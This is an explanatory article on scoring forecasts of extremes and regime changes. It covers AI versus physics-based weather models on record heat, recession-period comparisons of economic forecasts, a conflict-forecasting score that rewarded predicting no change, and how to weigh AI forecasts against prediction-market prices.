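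The best forecast under the outcome-weighted version is the average outcome given that the threshold is exceeded. On the day with a 10% chance of 42 °C, that average is 42 °C, however unlikely that temperature is. Under the threshold-weighted version, the best forecast is the ordinary mean if the mean lies above the threshold. If the mean lies below the threshold, any forecast at or below the threshold is equally good.

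The mean in the example is 33 °C. A forecaster who predicts 33 °C gets an outcome-weighted error of 81 and an expected threshold-weighted error of 0.4. A forecaster who predicts 42 °C gets 0 on the first measure and 32.4 on the second. Neither forecast is much use to someone deciding whether to open a cooling centre. That person needs to know that there is a 10% chance of 42 °C.

The threshold-weighted formula gives the usual squared error if both the forecast x and the outcome y exceed the threshold t, and zero if neither does. The penalty is (y − t)² for a miss, where only the outcome exceeds the threshold, and (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) for a false alarm, where only the forecast does.

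With the threshold again at 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C is a miss and gets a penalty of 4. A forecast of 42 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C is a false alarm and gets a penalty of 4 + 8 = 12, although both forecasts are wrong by four degrees. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this factor of three in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* and warn against reading it as a judgment about real-world losses. The factor holds only when forecast and outcome are equally far from the threshold. A forecast of 41 °C on a day that reaches 36 °C gets a penalty of 9, while the mirror-image miss, 39 °C on a day that reaches 44 °C, gets 16.

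### Tail properties that no score can check

Scoring methods of this kind cannot assess some properties of extremes, such as the largest possible loss or how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that no score for these properties has an expected value that is best only when the forecaster reports the true quantity. Such scores do exist for the mean and for percentiles.

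Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a suitable score exists, and that the largest possible loss is 10 in world A and 1,000 in world B. Reporting 10 must then have the better expected score in world A, and reporting 1,000 must have the better expected score in world B. If the world is B with some probability and A otherwise, the difference between the two expected scores changes linearly with that probability, so the reports score equally well at some probability strictly between 0 and 1. But the largest possible loss in any such mixture is 1,000, so the report of 10 is wrong and should score worse. Therefore, no suitable score exists.

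Asking forecasters for the whole distribution does not solve this. If a forecaster adds a very small chance of a far more dangerous distribution to the true one, the expected value of any proper score barely changes, even though the worst case may be completely different. Brehmer and Strokorb show that the change in expected score can be made arbitrarily small, even for weighted scores.

Evaluators can still compare forecasts of whether a stated level, such as an existing temperature record, will be exceeded, if they have enough data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists. No average score can show that a forecaster is right about how bad things could get beyond anything in the data.

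### AI weather models and broken records

A current dispute about AI weather models centres on the choice of score. Physics-based models solve the equations of atmospheric motion, while AI models learn from a few decades of past weather. AI models now match or beat the leading physics-based models on standard benchmarks, but a record-breaking heatwave is hotter than anything in their training data for that place. Some meteorologists therefore suspected that AI models would fail just when people most needed a forecast.

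The early evidence conflicted. In 2024, Olivetti and Messori found AI models marginally better than a physics-based model on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. In 2026, Zhang and co-authors found physics-based models better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Both teams measured errors when an extreme had occurred, so selection by outcome alone cannot explain why they disagreed. But they defined extremes differently, and a record is much rarer than a top-5% event.

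Biegert and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2026 study, compared several scores on the same data. They used forecasts from three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) and from HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four models started from the same estimates of the weather, and the team checked the forecasts against the same estimates. The forecasts started at 708 times in 2022 and covered one to ten days ahead. A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and calendar month. The main results covered land outside Antarctica.

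The ranking depended on the score:

- With the outcome-weighted squared error, HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind records at all forecast lengths, and Pangu-Weather was generally worst.
- With the threshold-weighted squared error, HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer forecast lengths, and Aurora was generally best.
- With a score that first corrects each model's systematic errors, the results were mixed. Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold records at medium to long lengths, and Aurora was best on heat records at ten days.

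The published rates of misses and false alarms help to explain the reversal. For every 1,000 heat records that occurred at a grid point, they imply the following counts:

| | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms | Share of threshold-weighted error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 | 86% |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 | 59% |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 | 19% |
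| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 | 31% |

HRES forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, while the AI models forecast far too few. A score computed only on the records that occurred leaves out HRES's 990 false alarms, but the threshold-weighted error counts them, often heavily.

The AI models' forecasts are cautious largely because of training. Developers typically train them to minimise squared or absolute error, which pushes their forecasts towards the mean or median of the possible outcomes. On the day with a 10% chance of 42 °C, a model trained on squared error should forecast 33 °C. A single run of a physics-based model is meant to represent one possible version of the weather, so it will sometimes show 42 °C, often on the wrong day.

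Neither squared-error score reflects how much misses and false alarms harm the people who rely on the forecasts. Compared with Aurora, HRES catches 263 more heat records per 1,000 and raises 878 more false alarms. If those were the only two options and all errors of one kind were equally harmful, HRES would be preferable when a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital preparing for a heatwave might well consider a missed record that much worse, while an event organiser might not. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 2 for both cold and wind records.

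### Calibration and information

The user may have better options than taking either model's forecasts at face value. If a model is always too cautious by the same amount, a forecaster can learn to issue a warning when the model's prediction comes close to the record. To see how much of the gap was fixable in this way, Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted error into three parts:

mean score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

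Uncertainty measures how variable the weather is and is the same for every model. Computing the other two components involves replacing each forecast with the average outcome that followed similar forecasts, while ensuring that a higher original forecast never gets a lower corrected value. Miscalibration is the error that this correction removes. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts are than a constant forecast, so it measures the information the forecasts contain.

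All four models had similar discrimination, although Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration, which rose sharply for HRES at longer forecast lengths. The apparent advantage of either kind of model on records therefore came mostly from how often it forecast them, and only slightly from how well it distinguished record-breaking days from ordinary ones.

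This result has limits. "Calibrated" here means that forecasts equal the average outcome, which a single physics-based run is not designed to produce. The data cover one year, and the weather estimates used to check the forecasts are closely related to HRES, which may have slightly improved HRES's results.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, an earlier paper from June 2026, Biegert, Allen and colleagues measured information directly. They converted each single-number forecast into the probability distribution that best fitted the outcomes, while requiring that a larger forecast always led to a larger distribution. They then scored the distributions with the twCRPS and called the result the threshold-weighted potential CRPS. This score gave mixed results in the 2022 comparison.

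On forecasts for 2020, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and forecast length the researchers tested. For values above the historical 99th percentile, an AI model called FuXi was the best of four models in 28% of the combinations of place, variable and forecast length, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%. The AI models had trained on the same kind of weather estimates used as the reference standard, but the results were broadly similar when the researchers switched the reference to ECMWF's operational estimates.

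The scores show only potential performance, because the researchers fitted the corrections to the same outcomes they used for scoring. They checked how much this mattered by fitting corrections for Pangu-Weather and HRES on data from 2018 and 2019 and applying them to 2020. The ranking mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the gap between potential and achieved performance generally widened at more extreme thresholds. A forecaster correcting a model's predictions of record-breaking weather has very few past examples to learn from.

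### Probability forecasts of record heat

Newer AI weather models produce probabilities themselves by generating many forecasts for the same period. Evaluators can compare these directly with the ensembles that weather centres already run, which are sets of physics-based forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's ensemble and a statistically corrected version of it, using temperatures over land in 2022.

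The results for record heat three days ahead were:

| | Brier skill score against ECMWF's ensemble | Actual records ÷ records forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's ensemble | 0% | 1.48 |
| Corrected ensemble | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 |

A model that predicted records exactly as often as they happened would have a 1 in the right-hand column. The Brier scores cover every day, so the AI models could not have gained their lead by predicting records indiscriminately. The AI models also beat ECMWF's original ensemble at every forecast length from 12 hours to five days.

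Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of actual records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble. For the corrected ensemble this was 9–16%, about the same as the 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Judged only on actual records, those two would look equally good, even though the corrected ensemble forecast records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred and its Brier skill score was 10 percentage points lower.

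Wessel and colleagues also found that, when a record was broken, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble more than 80% of the time, so it had a much smaller error on records than that average. They attribute this to a single run not shrinking towards the mean, rather than to greater skill.

The choice of reference standard also affected the results. ECMWF's operational estimates of the 2022 weather contain 795,818 record-breaking cases, and ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contains 622,799. Only 317,268 cases are in both. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when Wessel and colleagues used the operational estimates, but the results were mixed with ERA5, and the ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. In 2020, by contrast, an AI model trained on ERA5 beat the ensemble when ERA5 was the standard and came last when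 the operational estimates were.

The forecasts were checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 improved on the ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%. This is good evidence that the AI models' advantage is real, though smaller than the comparison with ECMWF's own estimates suggests.

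The best probabilistic AI models therefore forecast record heat better than the physics-based ensemble that ECMWF ran in 2022. *Beyond the record* (2026) extends the comparison to other kinds of weather and finds that probabilistic AI systems beat leading physics-based ones for most variables and forecast lengths it examined, even for events that exceed local records. Wessel and colleagues caution that tropical cyclones and extreme rain are harder to assess because there are fewer events.

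Results are more mixed for AI models that give a single forecast. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes a study in which these models outperformed HRES on temperature extremes in the tropics but did worse at higher latitudes. In California, AI models forecast surface winds about as well as global physics-based models but clearly less well than a high-resolution regional one. Because these strata are geographical, evaluators can define them before any forecast is made, and outcomes don't affect which cases they contain.

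The review also cites a study of US forecasts more than two weeks ahead, in which AI models were better on average but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves. Physics-based models predicted those cold waves reasonably well. The average could have concealed a serious weakness in the AI models, or the result could partly reflect selecting cases by outcome, which favours models prone to forecasting extreme cold. Scoring both kinds of model on every period in which either one forecast a cold wave would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would include forecast cold waves that did not occur.

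## Forecasts in recessions and other changes of regime

If a forecasting tool is most useful when conditions change, its lead over the baseline should be larger in those periods than in calm ones. Economists have tested this on recessions. In a 2013 handbook chapter, Marcelle Chauvet and Simon Potter scored forecasts of US growth separately for recessions and expansions. According to *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters* (Siliverstovs and Wochner, 2020), Chauvet and Potter found that models typically made larger errors in recessions, but that sophisticated models beat a simple baseline by the most in those periods. In expansions, the sophisticated models were often no better than the baseline, or even worse.

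### Results for 216 economic series

Siliverstovs and Wochner checked whether this holds for 216 US series, including output, employment, prices and interest rates. Their baseline was an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own last four quarterly values. They compared it with a dynamic factor model, which adds five "factors" that summarise the shared movements of about a hundred other series. The forecasts run from 1985 to mid-2018.

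The table gives the factor model's typical error (root mean squared error) divided by the baseline's. A ratio below 1 means the factor model did better.

| Quarters ahead | Median ratio, all periods | Expansions | Recessions | Series improved, all periods | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.009 | 0.953 | 49.5% | 38.9% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 1.006 | 1.038 | 0.943 | 45.8% | 25.0% | 63.0% |
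| 4 | 1.006 | 1.065 | 0.913 | 47.7% | 24.5% | 69.4% |

Over the whole period, the factor model does not seem to improve forecasts for the median series. In recessions, however, its median error was 5% below the baseline's one quarter ahead and 9% below four quarters ahead. For the 5% of series that it helped most, errors one quarter ahead fell by at least 41% in recessions and 7.5% in expansions.

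The factor model did better only in recessions for about 45% of series. It did better in both recessions and other periods for 20%, and in neither for 30%.

The factor model did relatively better in recessions than in expansions for 67% of series at one quarter, 73% at two and 81% at four. For those series, the full-sample ratio overstated the model's performance in expansions and understated it in recessions, because the full-sample ratio always lies between the ratios for the two periods.

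However, the average does not simply drown out the recessions. Errors are larger then, and squaring them gives those few quarters a lot of weight. These are the ratios for four well-known series, one quarter ahead:

| | All periods | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.018 | 1.166 | 0.768 |
| Hours worked | 0.899 | 1.030 | 0.560 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.837 | 0.964 | 0.507 |
| Consumer prices | 1.109 | 1.000 | 1.338 |

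For GDP, the average does not show a 23% improvement in recessions. For hours worked, the factor model was 10% better on average but slightly worse in expansions. The ratios imply that recessions produced about a third of the baseline's total squared error for hours worked, though they made up only about a tenth of the quarters. An average can therefore understate a tool's performance in times of change or overstate it in ordinary times.

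### The Giacomini and White test

Someone who can switch between two forecasts needs to know when to do so. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, devised a test of whether anything known at forecast time predicts which forecast will do better. *Econometrica* published it in 2006, and economists now use it widely. It has four steps:

1. For each period, subtract the tool's loss (its squared error, for example) from the baseline's. A positive difference means that the tool did better.
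2. Choose some variables that were known when the forecasts were made, such as a constant equal to 1 and a warning indicator equal to 1 or 0.
3. Multiply the loss difference by each variable, and average each product over all periods.
4. Test whether these averages are all zero, apart from chance.

For forecasts one period ahead, the test statistic is:

T = n Z̄′ Ω⁻¹ Z̄

Here n is the number of forecasts, Z is the list of products for one period and Z̄ is its average. Ω is the average of ZZ′, which measures how noisy the products are. With two variables, T exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time if nothing known in advance predicts the better forecast. With the constant alone, T tests whether the two average losses are equal.

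Suppose a warning preceded 10 of 100 quarterly forecasts. The tool's gain over the baseline averages 9 after a warning and −1 otherwise, so its overall average is (10 × 9 − 90 × 1) / 100 = 0, and comparing the tool's average performance with the baseline's would show no difference. Multiplying each gain by the warning indicator sets the 90 gains without a warning to zero, so the average over all 100 quarters becomes 0.9. If the gains have a standard deviation of 12 after a warning and 5 otherwise, T is about 7.1 and the p-value is 0.03.

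If the test finds a difference, Giacomini and White suggest regressing past loss differences on the same variables, then using the variables' current values to choose between the forecasts for the next period. In the example, the rule is to use the tool after a warning and the baseline otherwise. Over the 100 quarters, that rule would have reduced the average loss by 0.9 compared with using either forecast throughout.

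The result depends on which variables the evaluator chooses. Leaving out the relevant one can hide a real difference, and adding many irrelevant ones makes it harder to detect. An evaluator who tries many variables and reports only the best result will also find differences due to luck.

*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* raises the more basic objection that the hypothesis of equal expected accuracy in every state cannot be true when forecasters re-estimate their models on a moving window of data, as the test assumes. If that is right, rejecting the hypothesis means little by itself, and the size of the difference in each state matters more.

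### Recession dates and hindsight

This test can validly use a warning issued before the forecast as a variable, but not an official recession date, because recessions are dated after they begin. The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates US recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. The committee also looks at measures such as output and employment, which are among the series the models forecast.

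Scoring recessions separately therefore runs into the forecaster's dilemma, because a model that predicts downturns too readily tends to do well in recessions and badly in expansions. The factor model's GDP forecasts follow this pattern, so they are weak evidence that it can identify a recession. Its unemployment forecasts are stronger evidence, because their error was lower in both recessions and expansions, and 16% lower over all quarters, a figure that involves no selection.

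Evaluators could avoid hindsight by selecting the quarters in which the two forecasts differed by more than a stated margin. Siliverstovs and Wochner found that the two models' squared errors were usually nearly equal in expansions, especially after long periods of growth, and further apart in recessions. Many of the disagreement cases would therefore probably fall in recessions, but they would also include any expansion quarters in which the factor model wrongly predicted a downturn.

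### Estimating a threshold

Another way to avoid recession dates is to define the states by an observable variable. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2020), in *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, do this and let the data determine the level at which the forecasts' relative performance changes:

gain = μ + θ · 1{S ≤ γ} + noise

The tool's average gain is μ when the observable variable S is above the threshold γ, and μ + θ otherwise. The hypothesis of equal performance is that μ and θ are both zero.

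The researchers calculated a test statistic at each candidate threshold, leaving out extreme values of S, and then took the largest statistic or an average. Trying many thresholds makes a large statistic more likely by chance, so they simulated how large it would get if the forecasts were equally good. They also simulated pairs of forecasts that were equally good overall but differed on each side of a threshold. A standard test of average performance detected these differences no more often than it would produce false positives by chance.

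The result of their first application contradicted the idea that sophisticated forecasts are most useful in turbulent times. They forecast the yearly US equity premium, the extra return on stocks over safe assets, from 1940 to 2017. The baseline was the average premium over the previous 20 years, and each competitor used one economic predictor. S was stock market volatility.

The test based on the largest statistic showed a difference for two of nine predictors, the long-term government bond yield and the term spread (the gap between long-term and short-term yields). Both did significantly worse than the simple mean when volatility was high. When it was low, the term spread did significantly better than the mean, and the bond yield did about equally well. The two predictors may do worse in volatile periods because relationships estimated from 20 years of data no longer hold when markets are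 in turmoil.

But a revised version of the paper, Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, points the other way. It used monthly forecasts from 1966 to 2011 and defined the states by GDP growth. Of seven predictors, only the term spread differed significantly from the baseline, the mean forecast. Its mean squared error was 4.8% lower than the baseline's when growth was low and 4.1% higher otherwise.

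The revised paper also reports forecasts of US industrial production from 1971 to 2019, with the states defined by an index of financial conditions. Adding data on job vacancies or new orders for durable goods to an autoregressive baseline raised the mean squared error by 9–10% in ordinary conditions but lowered it by 3–6% when financial conditions were tight. Here these two predictors did help most under stress, but the gains were modest, and the other six showed no clear benefit.

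The conflicting equity results are hard to reconcile, because growth is often low when volatility is high. The two versions differ in period, frequency and the variable that defines the states. Investors can observe volatility almost immediately, whereas the GDP series was a 2021 estimate that no forecaster had at the time. The hindsight objection therefore applies more strongly to the low-growth result. Both versions also use thresholds estimated from the whole sample, so neither shows that an investor could have switched forecasts profitably.

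### Few recessions, few independent tests

The evidence from recessions also comes from very few events. *A Test for State-Dependent Predictive Ability based on a Markov-Switching Framework* (Fossati, 2018) compares two models' forecasts of US GDP growth for 96 quarters from 1987 to 2010, using data available at the time. The baseline model was autoregressive, and the other added a factor and an estimated probability of recession.

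The two models' average losses over the whole period did not differ significantly. When Fossati separated official recessions from expansions, the competitor was significantly better in recessions and about equal in expansions. He then fitted a model that sorts the loss differences into two hidden regimes without using recession dates. In one regime the competitor's squared error averaged 24.7 lower, and in the other the two models were almost equal.

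The competitor's advantage came from just four quarters in two recessions, those of 1990–91 and 2007–09. It had no advantage in the 2001 recession.

Fossati's method infers the regimes from the forecasts' own losses instead of using official dates. It can show that an advantage was concentrated in a few periods, but a user would still need some way to recognise the next such period. Odendahl and colleagues also warn that tests of this kind usually assume normally distributed noise. Loss differences often include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and the tests can misclassify these as a second regime.

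Counting quarters exaggerates the evidence, because quarters in the same recession share the same causes. If each recession counts as one trial and the two forecasts are equally good, the tool has a 1 in 8 chance of doing better in all three. It would have to do better in five in a row for that chance to fall to 1 in 32. The 216 series that Siliverstovs and Wochner studied do not solve the problem, because they all went through the same three recessions.

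Evaluators can at least show where a model's advantage came from. Siliverstovs and Wochner calculated the difference in squared error between models for every quarter and kept a running total. A steady advantage makes the total rise gradually, while a few lucky or brilliant forecasts make it jump. For most series, the differences came mainly from large, temporary jumps, typically during recessions. Repeating the comparison with each recession left out in turn would show whether the result depends on one of them.

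### A score that rewarded predicting no change

Evaluators can also try to reward forecasts of change through the score itself, instead of selecting periods of change. ViEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, tried this in a competition where teams forecast changes in monthly deaths from state-based violence in Africa. In an account for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the organisers say they added new scores to reflect direction as well as distance.

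One of these was TADDA, short for "targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation". Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, explain why it had almost the opposite effect. If X is the number of deaths in a month, the outcome y is the change in log(X + 1) since the last known month. The score for a forecast ŷ is:

TADDA = |ŷ − y| + penalty

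Lower scores are better. The penalty applies only when the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of a tolerance band from −0.048 to 0.048, or roughly a 5% change either way. It equals the distance from the forecast to the nearer edge of the band.

A forecast of no change is always inside the band, so it never incurs the penalty, even if a war breaks out. Only forecasters who commit themselves to a direction can incur it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that y will be 0.5 and a 40% chance that it will be −0.5. The expected scores are:

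| Forecast | Absolute error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.048 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under absolute error, the forecaster should predict the escalation. Under TADDA, the best forecast is at the edge of the tolerance band, and even predicting no change beats predicting the escalation. In this example, predicting a large change is worthwhile only if the forecaster is more than two-thirds sure of the direction.

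No model in the competition beat the no-change forecast on TADDA. To show that this was largely due to the score, Bracher and colleagues built a simple model that treated the death counts of the last nine months as equally likely to recur. They derived two sets of forecasts from it, one to minimise squared error and the other to minimise TADDA. The table gives average scores for country forecasts two to seven months ahead, from 2017 to 2019.

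| | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| ViEWS's combined forecast | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Simple model, designed for squared error | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple model, designed for TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

The no-change forecast was by far the worst of the four on squared error but beat two of the other three on TADDA. The third beat it on both measures, partly by predicting exactly zero change 79% of the time, when 72% of actual changes were zero. The competition's independent scoring committee noticed the problem and relied mainly on mean squared error.

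Before evaluators adopt a score for times of change, they should therefore work out which forecast gets the best expected score under it. Bracher and colleagues suggest using an ordinary error measure for the size of the change and a Brier score for the probability that deaths will rise. They also recommend collecting whole probability distributions, which the next ViEWS competition did. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2025) argue in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that distributions are closer to what policymakers need, because they include the small risk that a conflict will escalate catastrophically.

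## Scoring a forecaster where it departs from the market price

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 55 cents implies a probability of about 55%. These prices are a strong baseline. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes a study of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms, which found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

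A forecaster can have a worse average Brier score than the market price and still know something that traders have missed. This knowledge shows up in the forecaster's departures from the price rather than in a comparison of the two average scores.

### The return from betting on a departure

Let p be the forecast, q the market price at the same moment and y the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The forecaster's error, y − p, equals the market's error, y − q, minus the departure, p − q. Squaring both sides gives:

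(y − p)² = (y − q)² − 2(p − q)(y − q) + (p − q)²

Rearranging gives the betting identity:

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(y − q)² − (y − p)²] + (p − q)²

The left side is the profit from buying 2(p − q) contracts at price q, each of which gains y − q. If p is below q, the number of contracts is negative, which means selling contracts instead. The term in square brackets is the Brier gain, or how much lower (better) the forecaster's Brier score is than the market's. The last term is the squared departure.

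Suppose the forecast is 0.70 and the price is 0.55, so the bet is 0.30 contracts, twice the difference. If the event happens, the profit is 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135, the sum of a Brier gain of 0.1125 and a squared departure of 0.0225. If it does not happen, the profit is −0.30 × 0.55 = −0.165, the sum of a Brier gain of −0.1875 and the same squared departure.

The squared departure is never negative, so a forecaster can make money while being less accurate than the market. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the price is 0.50, the forecast is 0.90 and the true probability is 0.60. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.33 and the market's is 0.25, but the forecaster is right that the contract is too cheap. Buying 0.8 contracts at an expected profit of 0.10 each gives a total expected profit of 0.08. In the identity, this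 profit is the sum of a Brier gain of −0.08 and a squared departure of 0.16.

### The best weight in a blend

Someone who can see both the forecast and the price does not have to choose between them. They can use a blend, q + w(p − q), where a weight of 0 means the price alone and a weight of 1 means the forecast alone. Over many cases, the blend improves on the market's Brier score by:

gain = 2w × mean of (p − q)(y − q) − w² × mean of (p − q)²

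The gain is largest when the weight is:

w* = mean of (p − q)(y − q) / mean of (p − q)²

If D is the mean squared departure, then:

- The forecaster alone gains D(2w* − 1), so it beats the market only if w* is above 1/2.
- The best blend gains D × w*², and any weight between 0 and 2w* gives some improvement. The forecaster therefore improves a blend whenever w* is above 0.
- The betting return averages 2Dw*, so it is positive under the same condition.

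A negative w* means the forecaster tends to depart from the price in the wrong direction. A value above 1 means it departs in the right direction but not far enough. In the example from Gu and colleagues, w* is (0.4 × 0.1) / 0.16 = 0.25. The blend is then 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.60, which is the true probability.

The accuracy identity for yes-or-no verdicts is a special case. If p and q can only be 0 or 1, D is the disagreement rate and w* is the share of those disagreements that the tool gets right. D(2w* − 1) is then the difference in accuracy.

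A forecaster can get a positive w* without having new information. If market prices are too extreme, even a constant forecast of 0.5 will get a positive weight, because blending it in pulls the prices towards the middle. Against a calibrated market, its weight would be about zero. Evaluators can therefore compare the forecaster's weight with that of a constant 0.5 on the same questions. They should also test the weight on new cases, since a blend fitted to past outcomes always scores at least as well as the price on those outcomes.

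### The general theorem

Gu and colleagues prove that a similar identity holds for every strictly proper scoring rule. Each rule has a matching bet, and its expected profit is:

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

The score gap is the forecaster's expected advantage over the market under that rule. The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price, and for the Brier score it is the squared difference between them. The liquidity loss arises because buying contracts raises the price of later ones. If the divergence is at least as large as this loss, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can expect to profit from the matching bet.

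They also prove that this is essentially the only betting strategy with such a guarantee. With three or more outcomes, more intuitive strategies can fail:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Price | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| True probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Both the forecast and the prices are poor, but the forecast has the better expected Brier score. It departs most from the prices on outcome A, and buying only that contract loses 5 cents on average. The matching bet also sells outcome B, which is far too expensive, and has an expected profit of 0.72.

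Liquidity determines whether a less accurate forecaster can profit. Some markets use an automated market maker, software that raises the price by a formula as people buy. If the formula matches the Brier score, a bettor who pushes the price from q to p pays (p + q)/2 per contract on average. The liquidity loss then cancels the squared departure, so the profit equals the Brier gain. Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest prediction markets, match buyers with sellers instead, so a small bet may go through close to the quoted price.

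### Tests on AI forecasts

Gu and colleagues applied these bets to 94,453 forecasts by 18 model configurations, some of which differed only in their prompts. They used the buying and selling prices recorded on Kalshi and Polymarket but assumed the bets would not move those prices.

The table shows selected results for the Brier bet. The first three columns are percentages of the money bet. The last column can be calculated from them, because w* is the return divided by twice the squared departure.

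| | Brier gain | Squared departure | Return | Implied w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 29.0 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.9 | 15.9 | 26.7 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | 11.7 | 27.2 | 38.9 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | 16.8 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K3 | −15.0 | 19.9 | 4.8 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | 64.8 | −0.2 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | 45.6 | −6.8 | −0.07 |

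Five configurations had significantly better Brier scores than the market: the top three in the table, Claude Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with another prompt. All five made significant profits.

GPT-5.5 with prompt B also made a significant profit, although its Brier gain was negative. Its implied weight suggests that it should get about a quarter of the weight in a blend with the market price, even though a ranking by Brier score alone would make it seem to add nothing to the price. Kimi K3's return was also positive, but its confidence interval runs from −8% to 18%, so it may have had nothing to add.

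Relative to the money bet, GPT-5.4 departed from the market price much more than the leading models did, and its departures were worth almost nothing. The models did not all forecast the same events, so small differences between them mean little.

The size of a departure from the market price was informative for the strongest models. For the five configurations that beat the market, betting in proportion to the departure returned 20 to 30 percentage points more than betting equally on every market. It made little difference for most of the others.

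Gu and colleagues also ran a live pilot on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Gemini 3 received the market price with each question and started trading with $200. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets and finished with $360.67 after $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

One live trade is an example of a well-founded departure from the market price. The question was whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. A recent order was getting heavy news coverage, and "yes" cost 66 cents. The president had signed that order on 18 April, just before the period began. The model accounted for this and put the probability at 31%. The president signed no orders that week, and the agent made $19.23.

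The pilot shows that the strategy can work despite fees and limited liquidity, but a few weeks of small trades cannot establish that it is reliably profitable. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi, acknowledge this limitation.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) estimated a blending weight directly in *AIA Forecaster*. In their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several AI agents research a question independently and a supervising agent investigates their disagreements. A final statistical step then moves the combined forecast further from 0.5, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

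The test covered 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology, excluding those with little trading. Each market supplied one question at each of five dates, for 1,610 in total. The forecast and the market price were then blended using the weights between 0 and 1 that gave the lowest Brier score.

| | Liquid markets (1,610 questions) | ForecastBench market questions (76) |
|---|---|---|
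| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Market price | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Blend | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Weight on the forecaster | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 95% interval for the weight | 0.12 to 0.47 | 0.42 to 1.00 |

On the liquid markets, the forecaster scored worse than the market price, but a blend of the two scored better than either. The interval for the forecaster's weight in the blend lies entirely between 0 and 1/2, the range where a forecaster is less accurate than the market but blending it with the price still improves accuracy.

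The published figures also fit the formulas above. A weight of 0.33 and a Brier loss of 0.0152 imply a mean squared departure of about 0.045, or a typical departure of about 0.21. The best blend should then improve on the price by 0.045 × 0.33², or about 0.005, which is what Alur and colleagues found.

On the 76 questions from ForecastBench, the forecaster had access to the market price, which improved its Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075. The weight of 0.87 is therefore for a forecast that already used the price. The blend was slightly worse than the forecaster alone. It was scored on each question with a weight fitted to the others, and 75 questions are too few to fit a weight precisely. For the liquid markets, this test was also less strict than it looks, because when one question was left out, the other four about the same market remained, usually with the same answer. Leaving out whole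 markets would be a better check.

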